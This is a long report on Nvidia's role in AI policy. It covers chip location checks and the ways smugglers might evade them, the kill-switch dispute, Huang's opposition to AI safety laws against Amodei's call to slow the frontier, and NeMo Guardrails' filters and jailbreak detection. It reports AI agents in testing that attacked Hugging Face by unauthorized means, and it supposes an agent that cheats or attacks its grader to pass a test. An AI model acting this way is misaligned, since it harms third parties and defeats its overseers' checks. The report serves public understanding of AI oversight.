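Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds traveling each way, so at 200 kilometers per millisecond, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. It may be much closer, because cable detours and processing time in the network equipment and the chip can only make it seem farther away than it is. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometers from Singapore and the mainland is farther still, so the chip was in neither place. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight fiber.

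A smuggler could leave a small computer in Singapore to reply in place of a chip in Shanghai. Without the private key, that computer would have to forward the random number to Shanghai and wait for the signature, and the delay would reveal the relay. To defeat the check, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip, which is much harder. The smuggler could also speed up the relay with a radio link, since radio travels through air at nearly 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a cautious verifier used that speed in the formula, the 10-millisecond reply would put the chip within 1,500 kilometers, which still rules out Hainan.

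The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is roughly 130 kilometers from China, so a reply would have to reach a landmark there within 1.3 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays and the time the chip takes to sign could exceed that limit, causing an honest customer to fail the check. The server can subtract a known minimum signing time, and several landmarks can narrow the area, but inspection may be better near borders.

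This explains some of the disagreement over whether location-verification technology is ready. ASF and GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026) argues that the technology already exists, although GeoComply sells location checks and would profit from a mandate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* calls location verification unreliable and ineffective at scale. It is easy to show that a cooperative customer's chip is in Singapore and not Shanghai, but harder to verify the location of every chip in every country when some owners are trying to cheat.

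### What a location check cannot show

A location check does not show who is using a chip, so it would not detect a Chinese developer renting chips abroad. The Commerce Department's remote access rules cover such rentals, but they depend on cloud companies knowing their customers. The check also does not show what the chip is computing, so it cannot distinguish medical research from weapons design.

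When a chip doesn't respond to a location check, the reason is harder to determine. The chip may be broken, in storage or on a network that its owner keeps off the internet for security, or a smuggler may have taken it to China and disconnected it. The rule for chips that don't respond therefore matters more than the precision of the location measurement. Smugglers will disconnect their chips if there are no consequences, but doing so attracts attention if the owner must explain each missing response or show the chip to an inspector. This makes the change from a required report to an optional one in Huizenga's June text more important than it looks.

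Even a perfect check would reveal a diversion only after it had happened, and it would not recover the chips. It could still deter smuggling, since Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a buyer whose last shipment had disappeared, and investigators could start within days. It would also have caught the dummy servers, because an empty box cannot produce a valid signature, even if it is labeled correctly.

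### Nvidia's case against kill switches

In August 2025 Nvidia published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a statement by its chief security officer, David Reber. A backdoor is a built-in way around a system's normal access controls. Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

He was answering two governments. A US lawmaker had proposed checking chips' locations and limiting which chips could start up, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs*. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had summoned Nvidia at the end of July and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor in the H20, according to CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's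 tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature, but it published no technical evidence. Reber, a former US government cybersecurity official, repeated the denial in August, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

Beijing was discouraging purchases of the H20 at the time, so the regulator had reasons to raise the suspicion even if it didn't believe it. But the episode supports one of Nvidia's commercial worries, because no American law required tracking and a proposal alone had given a foreign government grounds to question Nvidia's products.

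Nvidia argues that a remote kill switch would create a single point of failure. If the US government or Nvidia could disable any chip remotely, the chips would have to recognize a secret command or key. Anyone who stole that secret, or found a flaw in the circuit that checked it, could disable chips everywhere at once. Owners could not protect themselves by disabling the switch, because a switch that owners could disable would be useless against smugglers. If the mechanism were built into the hardware, Nvidia could not fix a flaw in it with a software update. Reber compared this to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

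To show the stakes, Nvidia listed systems that use its GPUs, including medical scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. The Chip Security Act would not cover most of these, because Huizenga's amendment excludes products that companies do not design or market for AI data centers and does not apply inside the United States. But hospitals and banks abroad increasingly depend on AI that runs in data centers, so a stolen shutdown key could do serious damage even within those limits.

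Nvidia also cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted for telephones in 1993. The government would have held copies of the keys so that investigators with legal authority could listen in. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a major flaw, and the project collapsed. Each chip attached a block of data that identified the key to investigators, but only a 16-bit checksum protected that block. A user could find a fake block that passed the check after about 65,000 tries on average, and then use the encryption without letting the government listen in. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law describes the flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor, which is nearly the reverse of what Blaze found.

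Clipper is therefore weak evidence that criminals will take over a government's built-in control, but better evidence that users will find ways around one, which is also a problem for location checks. Nvidia's argument about stolen keys does not depend on Clipper, because attackers regularly steal signing keys and find flaws in remote management software, and a function that can stop a whole fleet of AI chips would be a very attractive target.

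### Reporting a location without allowing a shutdown

Nvidia's argument is strong against remote shutdown and much weaker against location reporting. In a location check, the chip signs a number and sends it to a server, which cannot use the reply to stop the chip's work or read its data. Attackers who took over the server could not turn off a data center, but they could learn roughly where chips are and falsify the results, and some customers would have good reason to object to that.

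Some risk remains because a bug in the software that receives the server's messages could let an attacker into the machine. Data center operators already accept this risk when they install monitoring software, and they reduce it by limiting what the software may do and fixing flaws when they find them. Nvidia could do the same with a software location check. Its statement left room for this, since Nvidia preferred software features under the user's control to permanent hardware ones, according to TweakTown's summary. The remaining dispute is whether customers should be free to turn the feature off. A customer who wants to smuggle chips will turn it off, so an optional check can help manage inventory but is nearly useless for enforcement.

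Supporters of the bill replied that they did not want the features Nvidia was attacking either. *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safety laws, argues that the act "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware.

This goes too far, because the clause provides that the act shall not be read as directing the department to require a kill switch, but does not prohibit one. A neighboring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The clause also covers any mechanism that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. The word "meaningfully" was not in the July 2025 draft, and it might allow a requirement that weakened security slightly. Even so, the supporters are right on the main point. A company could comply fully with the act without giving anyone the power to switch off a chip, and by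 July 2025 the House redraft had removed the passage of Cotton's bill that pointed toward such a power.

Nvidia sells a hardware monitor, Nvidia Sentry, in its 2026 platform for AI agents. Sentry can intervene against an agent while the data center's operator stays in charge. Nvidia therefore objects to hardware that can stop AI systems only when someone other than the customer controls it.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

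In December 2025, four months after Reber's statement, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor the performance and condition of their GPUs across data centers. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

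Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Nvidia belongs to the association, and Teter sits on its board. "Untested" was a strange word to use, since Nvidia was already offering customers Fleet Intelligence, which could locate their chips. But the two positions are not quite contradictory, because the association also represents companies that may have had no similar tool, and software that works for a willing customer may fail against a determined smuggler.

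Nvidia's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House bill and once worked as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when they discussed the technical questions with him, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this." His recollection would be weak evidence on its own. Foster said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. He also has an interest in the answer, because he has argued since the bill's introduction that the technical tools existed.

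On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out computing power for AI, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their Nvidia products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia is unlikely to have required the software of paying customers if it considered location checks infeasible.

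The requirement addresses a weakness, since smaller foreign cloud companies can buy chips in bulk and are harder to supervise than Amazon or Microsoft. Megaspeed, the Singapore company that US prosecutors are investigating, is presumably the sort of customer Nvidia had in mind. But smugglers also work through resellers and shell companies, which do not need to call themselves cloud providers.

Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is at most about 2 percent of the GPUs Nvidia has sold, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 13 million H100 equivalents. Even if all of those were newer Blackwell chips, each worth a little over two H100s, the total would be more than 5 million GPUs. Many of the GPUs not covered are in the United States, where no one needs to check for illegal export. But installing the software was optional, and the customers who installed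 it were probably the least likely to smuggle chips.

Because the requirement is private, Nvidia can also narrow the group of customers or end the program. Its announcement specified no penalty for customers whose chips stop responding. Huizenga's amendment would treat violations as breaches of export control law, which carries fines and prison terms. It would also let the department keep its own record of where each chip is and who uses it, and require anyone in the supply chain to provide that information.

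Nvidia's software could nevertheless help the department justify a stronger rule. Huizenga's amendment calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Chipmakers could argue for a weak rule as long as they maintained that tracking was infeasible. Now that Nvidia requires tracking of some customers, the department can point to a working product and ask why other exports should not meet the same standard. Nvidia would have an advantage over competitors that still had to build such a tool, which may help explain why it became more willing to accept a rule.

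Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a bill in the new year requiring advanced GPUs to have a license to operate. Someone would have to verify the license before the chip could connect. An attacker who disrupted the licensing system might then be able to stop large numbers of chips from working, so Nvidia's argument about single points of failure would apply much more strongly to Foster's bill than to the Chip Security Act.

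## Opposition to new AI safety laws

Chip rules restrict what Nvidia may sell, while most proposed AI safety laws would apply to the companies that use its chips. Nvidia has lobbied less visibly on those laws, but its executives have argued since 2023 that existing law covers most of what AI systems do. This position brought Huang into a public dispute in September 2026 with several AI developers that depend on Nvidia's chips, after they began asking governments to help them slow down.

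### Nvidia's position before 2026

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had just proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to get a license from a new oversight body. Dally told them that many uses of AI already fall under the laws that govern their industry. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licensing and certification, and thought the requirements could be looser for less risky uses.

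He dismissed concerns about losing control of AI, calling "uncontrollable artificial general intelligence," meaning a runaway system with abilities as broad as a person's, "science fiction and not reality." He argued that AI is a computer program limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it produces, so people will always decide how much power to give it.

Dally was therefore willing to let governments license particular uses of AI, but he did not endorse licensing the models themselves. A rule about uses would apply to a hospital that diagnoses patients with AI, but not to a developer still testing a general model before anyone has chosen a use for it.

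State legislatures moved faster than Congress. California enacted a law in September 2025 that makes developers of the most advanced models publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Much of the industry wanted federal preemption, a national rule that overrides or bars state laws on the same matter. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July to remove one version, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, from a budget bill.

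Huang sided with the industry. In November 2025 he complained to the Financial Times that the states might produce "50 new regulations." On December 3, after meeting Trump and Republican senators, he told reporters that state-by-state regulation would halt the industry and endanger national security, and that a federal regulation would be "the wisest." Eight days later Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Other technology companies and investors had pushed for such a step for months, so Huang's influence on the order is hard to judge.

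Nvidia was less publicly involved in fights over individual state bills. When California considered a stricter safety bill in 2024, the best-known corporate opponents were Google, Meta and OpenAI. However, Nvidia warns investors in its annual reports that AI regulation in the United States and the European Union could raise research costs, add reporting duties and put the company at a disadvantage.

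### The call to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), warning that automated AI research might produce systems no one could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing such research. The tools were meant to make a later slowdown possible, and the letter did not commit anyone to slow down now. The first 1,171 signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

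Huang made the opposite case in Washington that month. In an interview for Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), he said he wanted policymakers to stop listening to "science fiction," a phrase Dally had used three years earlier. He called predictions of human extinction "complete nonsense" and argued that scaring workers and companies away from AI was more dangerous.

On September 12, Amodei went further than the letter. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how a group of AI systems could pursue a goal by means nobody had authorized. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over the entire internet, potentially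 causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. Anthropic promised to do this whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose to stop training models.

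Support came within hours. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier," and Elon Musk's full reply as "Dario is right." *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed on the need for a slower pace. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reported that Altman had called that week for US regulation and an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

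### Huang's reply

Three days after the essay appeared, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Amodei and Huang in the same keynote at Dreamforce, the company's annual conference. Amodei asked companies to imagine a competitor's car having a brake failure and urged them to examine their own safety records, Stanciuc reports. Huang then told the audience that the industry needed no new laws or regulations.

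*Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian report, gives the fullest account of his reasoning. It reports that he called safety an engineering problem rather than a legal one. He considered the choice between speed and safety a false one and told companies to move as fast as they could, but added that a company should pause if it felt out of control or doubted that its product was safe.

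Congress was considering several different proposals at the time. Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, 鲍 lists an effort led by Senator Bernie Sanders to halt work on superintelligent AI until federal safety reviews were in place. Another bill would have the National Security Agency plan how to stop foreign powers from stealing AI technology. Taken literally, Huang's remark ruled out all of them. But his argument about engineering and market pressure hardly applies to foreign espionage, and federal preemption would normally require a new act of Congress. He was probably thinking of safety duties on developers. The remark is still hard to reconcile with his support for a federal regulation nine months before, unless he wanted it mainly to displace the states' laws.

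Later that week Huang told CBS News that there was no chance of AI ending the world by 2030, and that the industry should go as fast as it could regardless of anyone else. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) describes this as a reversal of his earlier advice to pause when out of control. It looks more like a change of emphasis, since Huang had given both pieces of advice together at Dreamforce and still told CBS that companies should not ship products before they were ready. His claim of zero risk by 2030 is harder to defend, because he has criticized Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, for giving about a 10 percent chance that AI destroys society without a scientific basis, yet offered no better basis for his own figure, which leaves no room for error.

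He made his case at greatest length on September 23, in a podcast interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times. His argument against new laws rests on four premises:

1. Containing AI systems and aligning them with what people want are engineering problems.
2. Existing law already holds companies liable for the harm their products do.
3. A company that cannot control a system should not release it.
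4. No one forces the company to release it.

Most of his opponents would accept much of this. But the premises show only that companies can and should behave safely, and the case against new laws requires that they will. Liability and market pressure have to ensure this, so the second premise matters most.

### Safety as an engineering problem

Huang told Klein that the testers in the OpenAI incident had not isolated their agents properly and had not told the software which ways of reaching its objective were off limits (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). He saw nothing mysterious in either fault. According to 虎嗅网, he said that engineers have long managed many programs running together, and that terms now applied to agents, such as "spawn" and "kill," are decades-old names for operations on ordinary programs. He also played down recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build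 better AI, saying that engineers have always used computers to design the next generation of computers, though he acknowledged that this cycle was getting faster.

This view has a practical advantage over vague alarm because it directs attention to faults people can fix. Amodei agrees with much of it. He describes today's models as a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong and wants more time for researchers to use it. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The two men differ mainly on whether the repairs will be ready before the systems become much more dangerous.

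The second fault is also harder to fix than the first. Engineers can list the network addresses an agent may contact, but not every unacceptable way of reaching a goal. An agent told to score well on a test might cheat, attack the grading system or steal the answers, and a developer who forbids all three may have overlooked a fourth. Klein asked what should happen if the laboratories do not know how to solve this. Huang answered that they should not release the product. That leaves the engineering problem unsolved, and his argument then depends on his third premise.

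An engineering problem can also be a legal one. Keeping an aircraft in the air is an engineering problem, but governments still require airlines to prove that their aircraft are safe. Engineers work out how to prevent a failure, and the law can determine who must do so and who checks. Huang's contrast between engineering and law is therefore a reason to let engineers choose the technical methods, but not to let them decide whether to use those methods.

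### How far liability reaches

Huang responded to calls for regulation by saying that existing law should be used. "I'm saying that we have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," he told Klein, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026). He mentioned civil and criminal liability. Under American product liability law, people injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that the maker was careless. They can also sue for negligence, which requires showing that the company failed to take reasonable care.

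Courts have begun to apply liability law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over her son's suicide. Liability has an advantage over regulation because legislators don't have to predict what will go wrong or prescribe a remedy. A company usually knows its product best, and the prospect of paying for an accident gives it a reason to use that knowledge to prevent one.

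The incentive weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company has assets of $100 billion, and its system has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected harm is

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

but the company can lose no more than its assets, so its expected payment is only

0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

A $2 billion precaution that removed the risk would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the company more than it saved. The legal economist Steven Shavell gave this problem in the 1980s as one of the main reasons to use safety regulation alongside liability. Amodei estimates that his scenario would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is enough for the problem to arise even with very valuable companies. A company could buy insurance, but insurers also limit what they will pay.

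Harm spread across many people raises different problems. If an AI system helped criminals steal $40 from each of ten million people, $400 million in total, few victims would have lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Those who did sue would have to show which company's system the criminals had used and that a fault in it caused their loss. Class actions, in which many people sue together, help more with the small size of each claim than with proving these points.

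Some of these limits already apply to ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One insurer estimated the outage cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike's standard contract limited most claims to roughly the fees a customer had paid. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued anyway and was still in court a year later. Courts are also often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses when the person suing had no contract with the company.

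Huang told Klein that if laboratories said their experiments would inevitably escape and damage the world, "we have to shut the labs down," because the harm to humanity would be too great. Closing laboratories is a stronger remedy than most of his opponents propose, but liability does not provide it. A court can order a company to stop a dangerous activity, though someone must first bring a case and produce evidence that the company itself may hold. Otherwise, the laboratory would have to close voluntarily or a government would need the power to close it. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a narrower government power to shut down individual systems.

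### Harm before release

Huang's third premise is about releasing products, but Klein pointed out that OpenAI was still testing the system that attacked Hugging Face and had not released it. Huang replied that the laboratory should find the root cause, study solutions and change its process so that the failure could not recur. He said a system should not have contact with the outside world until it is ready.

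That rightly extends his rule from finished products to experiments, but product liability, the law he relies on, generally concerns products that a company has sold or supplied to others. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence over a test that went wrong. Criminal law fits less well, because the main American computer crime statute punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. A prosecutor would have trouble proving that intent if the testers had neither ordered nor expected the attack.

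A developer can also run its most capable models inside the company for months before customers get them. Amodei worries most about the risk that arises at this stage, when a company uses AI to build the next AI. Huang responded on recursive self-improvement that companies need a release process, because customers cannot accept software that changes without warning. A release process protects those customers, but it does not govern what the company does with a model before release. Amodei's embedded evaluators would examine the training process as well as finished models, so they could in principle find a fault before it did harm.

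### Competitive pressure

Klein raised the employees' letter, which by then had more than 1,300 signatures. Huang rejected its claim that competition prevents a company from slowing down on its own. "These are companies with agency," he said, adding that a company that believes its product is unsafe can decide not to launch it.

The signatories were describing incentives, which leave a company free to slow down but make doing so less profitable. Suppose two AI companies each earn 10 if both slow down and 8 if both race. If only one slows down, it earns 3 and its competitor earns 12. Each company earns more by racing, whether the other slows down (12 rather than 10) or races (8 rather than 3). Both therefore race and earn 8, although both would have preferred 10. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Huang is right that either company could slow down, but a safety policy is fragile if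 it depends on one of them choosing to earn 3 instead of 8.

The best evidence for Huang's position is that companies sometimes accept such costs. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He also describes a "race to the top," in which responsible practices attract recruits and competitors then copy those practices. If that works well, the numbers in the example are wrong and caution pays for itself. Amodei thinks it works only in part. He still regards competition toward lower standards as "very real," and he outlines legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and pacing at the frontier.

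Nvidia itself argues from competitive pressure when it warns Washington that Huawei will take any Chinese sales American companies give up. Huang opposed state AI laws in 2025 partly on the grounds that the United States had to advance as quickly as possible. He can consistently hold that competition is a reason to sell chips but no excuse for releasing something unsafe. But if competition can discourage countries and chipmakers from showing restraint, it can presumably do the same to AI laboratories.

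Companies can escape a prisoner's dilemma by making an agreement, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Huang found this baffling. According to Dina, he told Klein he had never before known company heads to seek exemptions from antitrust or product liability rules to control their own speed.

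Antitrust law is a real obstacle to AI companies agreeing to slow development. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI face an antitrust lawsuit over such an agreement, which the plaintiffs call self-serving. Congress has granted narrow relief before, in a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust rules and protects them from some lawsuits for doing so. Huang's objection is stronger against relief from product liability. A company that asks for more time because its technology is dangerous should still have to pay for the damage that technology causes.

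### Auditors and the 80 percent figure

Huang accepted more outside scrutiny than his Dreamforce speech suggests. He told Klein that he supported third-party safety auditors for AI and compared them to independent financial auditors. Roach (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* that Huang was clear he did not oppose regulation as such.

The comparison with accounting counts against the view that no new law is needed. Federal law requires publicly traded American companies to have their accounts audited. In 2002, after the Enron scandal, Congress created a separate body to inspect the auditors, because companies had been choosing and paying firms that were reluctant to offend them. An AI company that hires an auditor voluntarily can also decide what the audit covers and may be able to keep the findings private. Amodei's first step resembles Huang's proposal, and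 the White House Accord encouraged similar steps, but Amodei also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies.

Huang also thinks AI companies put too little effort into checking their work. He estimated that Nvidia puts about 80 percent of its effort into verification, which means confirming that a design behaves as intended, and 20 percent into design. He said most AI laboratories put 80 percent into making their models more capable. He expects the laboratories' ratio to reverse, and said the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

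The figure for Nvidia is Huang's own, but a high share is plausible for a chip designer because circuits are hard to repair after manufacture, and a serious mistake can mean months of delay or an expensive recall. Intel set aside $475 million in 1994 to replace Pentium processors that made rare errors in division. Chipmakers therefore have strong commercial reasons to check their designs, which supports Huang's faith in market pressure.

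Verifying an AI model is different, though, because no one has a specification for how an agent should behave in every situation it may meet on the internet. A chip engineer can specify the correct answer to every division and test the circuit against it. An AI laboratory could therefore copy Nvidia's ratio and still have much less assurance. Nvidia's verification also establishes only that a chip works correctly, which it can do while running a dangerous model.

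Applying Huang's numbers would slow AI development more than his language implies. A laboratory might use 80 units of computing power to improve its models and 20 to evaluate them. If it reversed the ratio without buying more computing power, it would have 20 units for improving its models. If it instead increased evaluation tenfold to 200 units, and this made up 80 percent of the total, it would need 250 units and have 50 for improving its models. Both cases reduce the computing power used to improve models, which is roughly what Amodei wants. The second also requires two and a half times as much computing power overall, and much of the industry buys its computing power from Nvidia.

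### Who benefits from speed

Sizov notes that Huang's view is unsurprising because his company has earned so much from the AI boom and he would have little reason to welcome rules that might slow its sales. Huang told Klein that the world might eventually need a billion times as much computing. According to *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (董, 2026), he also said that a one-gigawatt AI data center costs $50 billion to build and can bring in $40 billion to $50 billion a year in rent.

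Huang's ownership of Nvidia shares has no bearing on whether his arguments about agency and liability are sound. His financial interest matters more when he asks people to trust his judgment, as he does with the zero percent figure. His main reply to those who raise alarms is that they do harm by discouraging young people from studying and weakening public support for the industry. He may be right, but this does not address his own incentives.

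Huang's opponents have interests too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown could help preserve its lead. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about commercial incentives but doubts that the industry should police itself. The same doubt applies to Huang's alternative, under which each company would decide for itself when its systems were safe enough to release.

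Huang did suggest that Nvidia might set a condition of its own. 董 reports that he said Nvidia would never supply computing power to systems that no human had helped evaluate. If Nvidia made this a condition of sale, it would have some of the authority that Huang does not want to give legislators. The condition would also be hard to enforce, because cloud companies own most of the chips and Nvidia does not normally control what their customers run on them.

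## NeMo Guardrails: filters around chatbots

By the time Huang called AI safety an engineering problem in September 2026, Nvidia had offered safety tools for more than three years. The first to come into wide use was NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for controlling what a chatbot discusses and says. Nvidia released it on April 25, 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia open-sources software to add guardrails to AI chatbots* (2023). It is open source, so anyone can use and change it for free.

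ChatGPT had come out five months earlier, and companies wanted similar chatbots for their own customers. But a general-purpose language model will answer questions about almost anything. *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI* (Etikala, 2026), a guide for developers, notes that without guardrails, a bank's customer service chatbot might explain check fraud or help someone bake a chocolate cake. In *Right on Track*, Nvidia's announcement of the toolkit, Jonathan Cohen described three kinds of guardrails. Topical guardrails keep a chatbot on the company's business, safety guardrails filter unwanted language and unreliable information, and security guardrails restrict which outside applications the chatbot can connect to.

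### How the rules work

*NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes software that sits between the user and the language model, with messages passing through it in both directions. A bank that rents its model from OpenAI usually cannot change the model's internals, but it can put its own rules around the model and keep them if it switches suppliers.

Developers write the rules in Colang, a language that mixes English with elements of the programming language Python. They name a kind of message, such as "ask about card fees," and list a few examples of how customers might phrase it. Rebedea and colleagues call this name a canonical form, because one standard form represents many wordings. Developers also write flows, which specify what the chatbot does after each kind of message.

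When a message arrives, the runtime converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and finds the developers' examples with the most similar numbers. The language model uses these examples to estimate the message's canonical form. The runtime then looks for a flow that matches this form. If it finds one, the flow's rules determine the next step exactly. Otherwise, the language model chooses a next step, using the existing flows as a guide. Finally, the model writes the reply.

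### One off-topic request at a bank

Nvidia's *Guardrail Types* lists five groups of checks in the current toolkit, covering input, dialogue, retrieved documents, tool use and output. For example, a customer might ask her bank's chatbot for a chocolate cake recipe and paste her account number into the same message.

The input check comes first. It can reject a message or alter it, according to Nvidia's *Guardrails Process*. Here it masks the account number and lets the message through because it finds nothing harmful in the part about cake.

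In the dialogue check, the runtime searches for examples similar to the user's message. The bank's developers have listed questions about films, weather and cooking under "ask off topic," and the language model assigns the new message the same label. The chatbot then follows the matching flow and replies that it cannot help.

Nvidia's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams* places the checks on documents and tools in this dialogue stage, but there is nothing for them to check in this case because a refusal requires neither. If the customer had asked about mortgage rates, the chatbot would have searched the bank's files, and the retrieval check could have removed an internal memo before the model read it. If she had asked to transfer $500, the tool check could have confirmed that the amount and the account were allowed before the transfer went ahead.

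The output check then examines the refusal before the customer sees it. If the model had added a recipe anyway, a check for off-topic answers could have removed it, but a check for harmful content would have let it through.

The bank could also have stopped the message with a topic filter at the input stage. Without that filter or any off-topic examples, the request might have matched no flow. The language model would then have chosen the next step, and the customer might have received her recipe.

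### The tests of 2023

Rebedea and colleagues tested the matching on 231 banking messages covering 77 kinds of request. The models they used are now obsolete, but the results show how much the toolkit depends on the developers' work. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced exactly the right canonical form for 77 percent of the messages with all the available examples, 65 percent with three examples for each kind of request, and 50 percent with one. Another OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, often generated new names and scored only 38 percent, but this rose to 73 percent when the software accepted names with a similar meaning.

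A second test measured moderation, the blocking of harmful content. The toolkit used a language model to check whether a user's message would lead a chatbot to break its rules, and whether the chatbot's reply was legal, ethical and harmless. The researchers tested it on 100 harmful prompts and 100 helpful ones.

| Model and checks | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
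| text-davinci-003, no checks | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003, input check | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003, input and output checks | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, no checks | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, input and output checks | about 99% | 2% |

The checks helped most where the model's own training was weak. For gpt-3.5-turbo, they stopped only about six more harmful prompts out of 100. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, since a result of 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 95 percent to nearly 100 percent. The researchers also chose prompts from the extremes, comparing those rated most harmful with genuine requests for help. A real chatbot also receives many messages in between.

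Two other checks dealt with false statements. One compared an answer with a source document and was right about 80 percent of the time. The other asked the model the same question several times and looked for inconsistent answers, which suggest that the model is making them up. On 20 questions with false premises, such as when an undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was founded, text-davinci-003 never recognized the problem by itself, while this check caught it 70 percent of the time.

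Naming the message, choosing the next step and writing the reply separately roughly tripled the cost and the waiting time. Rebedea and colleagues advised companies to combine the toolkit with models already trained to refuse harmful requests, rather than rely on it alone for safety.

### Specialized filters and their training data

On January 16, 2025, Nvidia released three smaller models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025). One detects harmful content, another keeps conversations on approved topics, and the third detects jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's restrictions. Nvidia said the users of NeMo Guardrails include the retailer Lowe's, the telecommunications software company Amdocs, and Cerence AI, which makes assistants for cars.

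The content model was trained on conversations that people had labeled safe or unsafe. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset, which has 34,248 samples and covers 12 core categories of risk, including violence, privacy and self-harm, and nine finer ones, such as fraud and malware. Twelve people in the United States labeled the conversations, with at least three judgments for each, and agreed about 74 percent of the time. They could mark doubtful cases "Needs Caution," which lets each company decide whether to block or allow such content.

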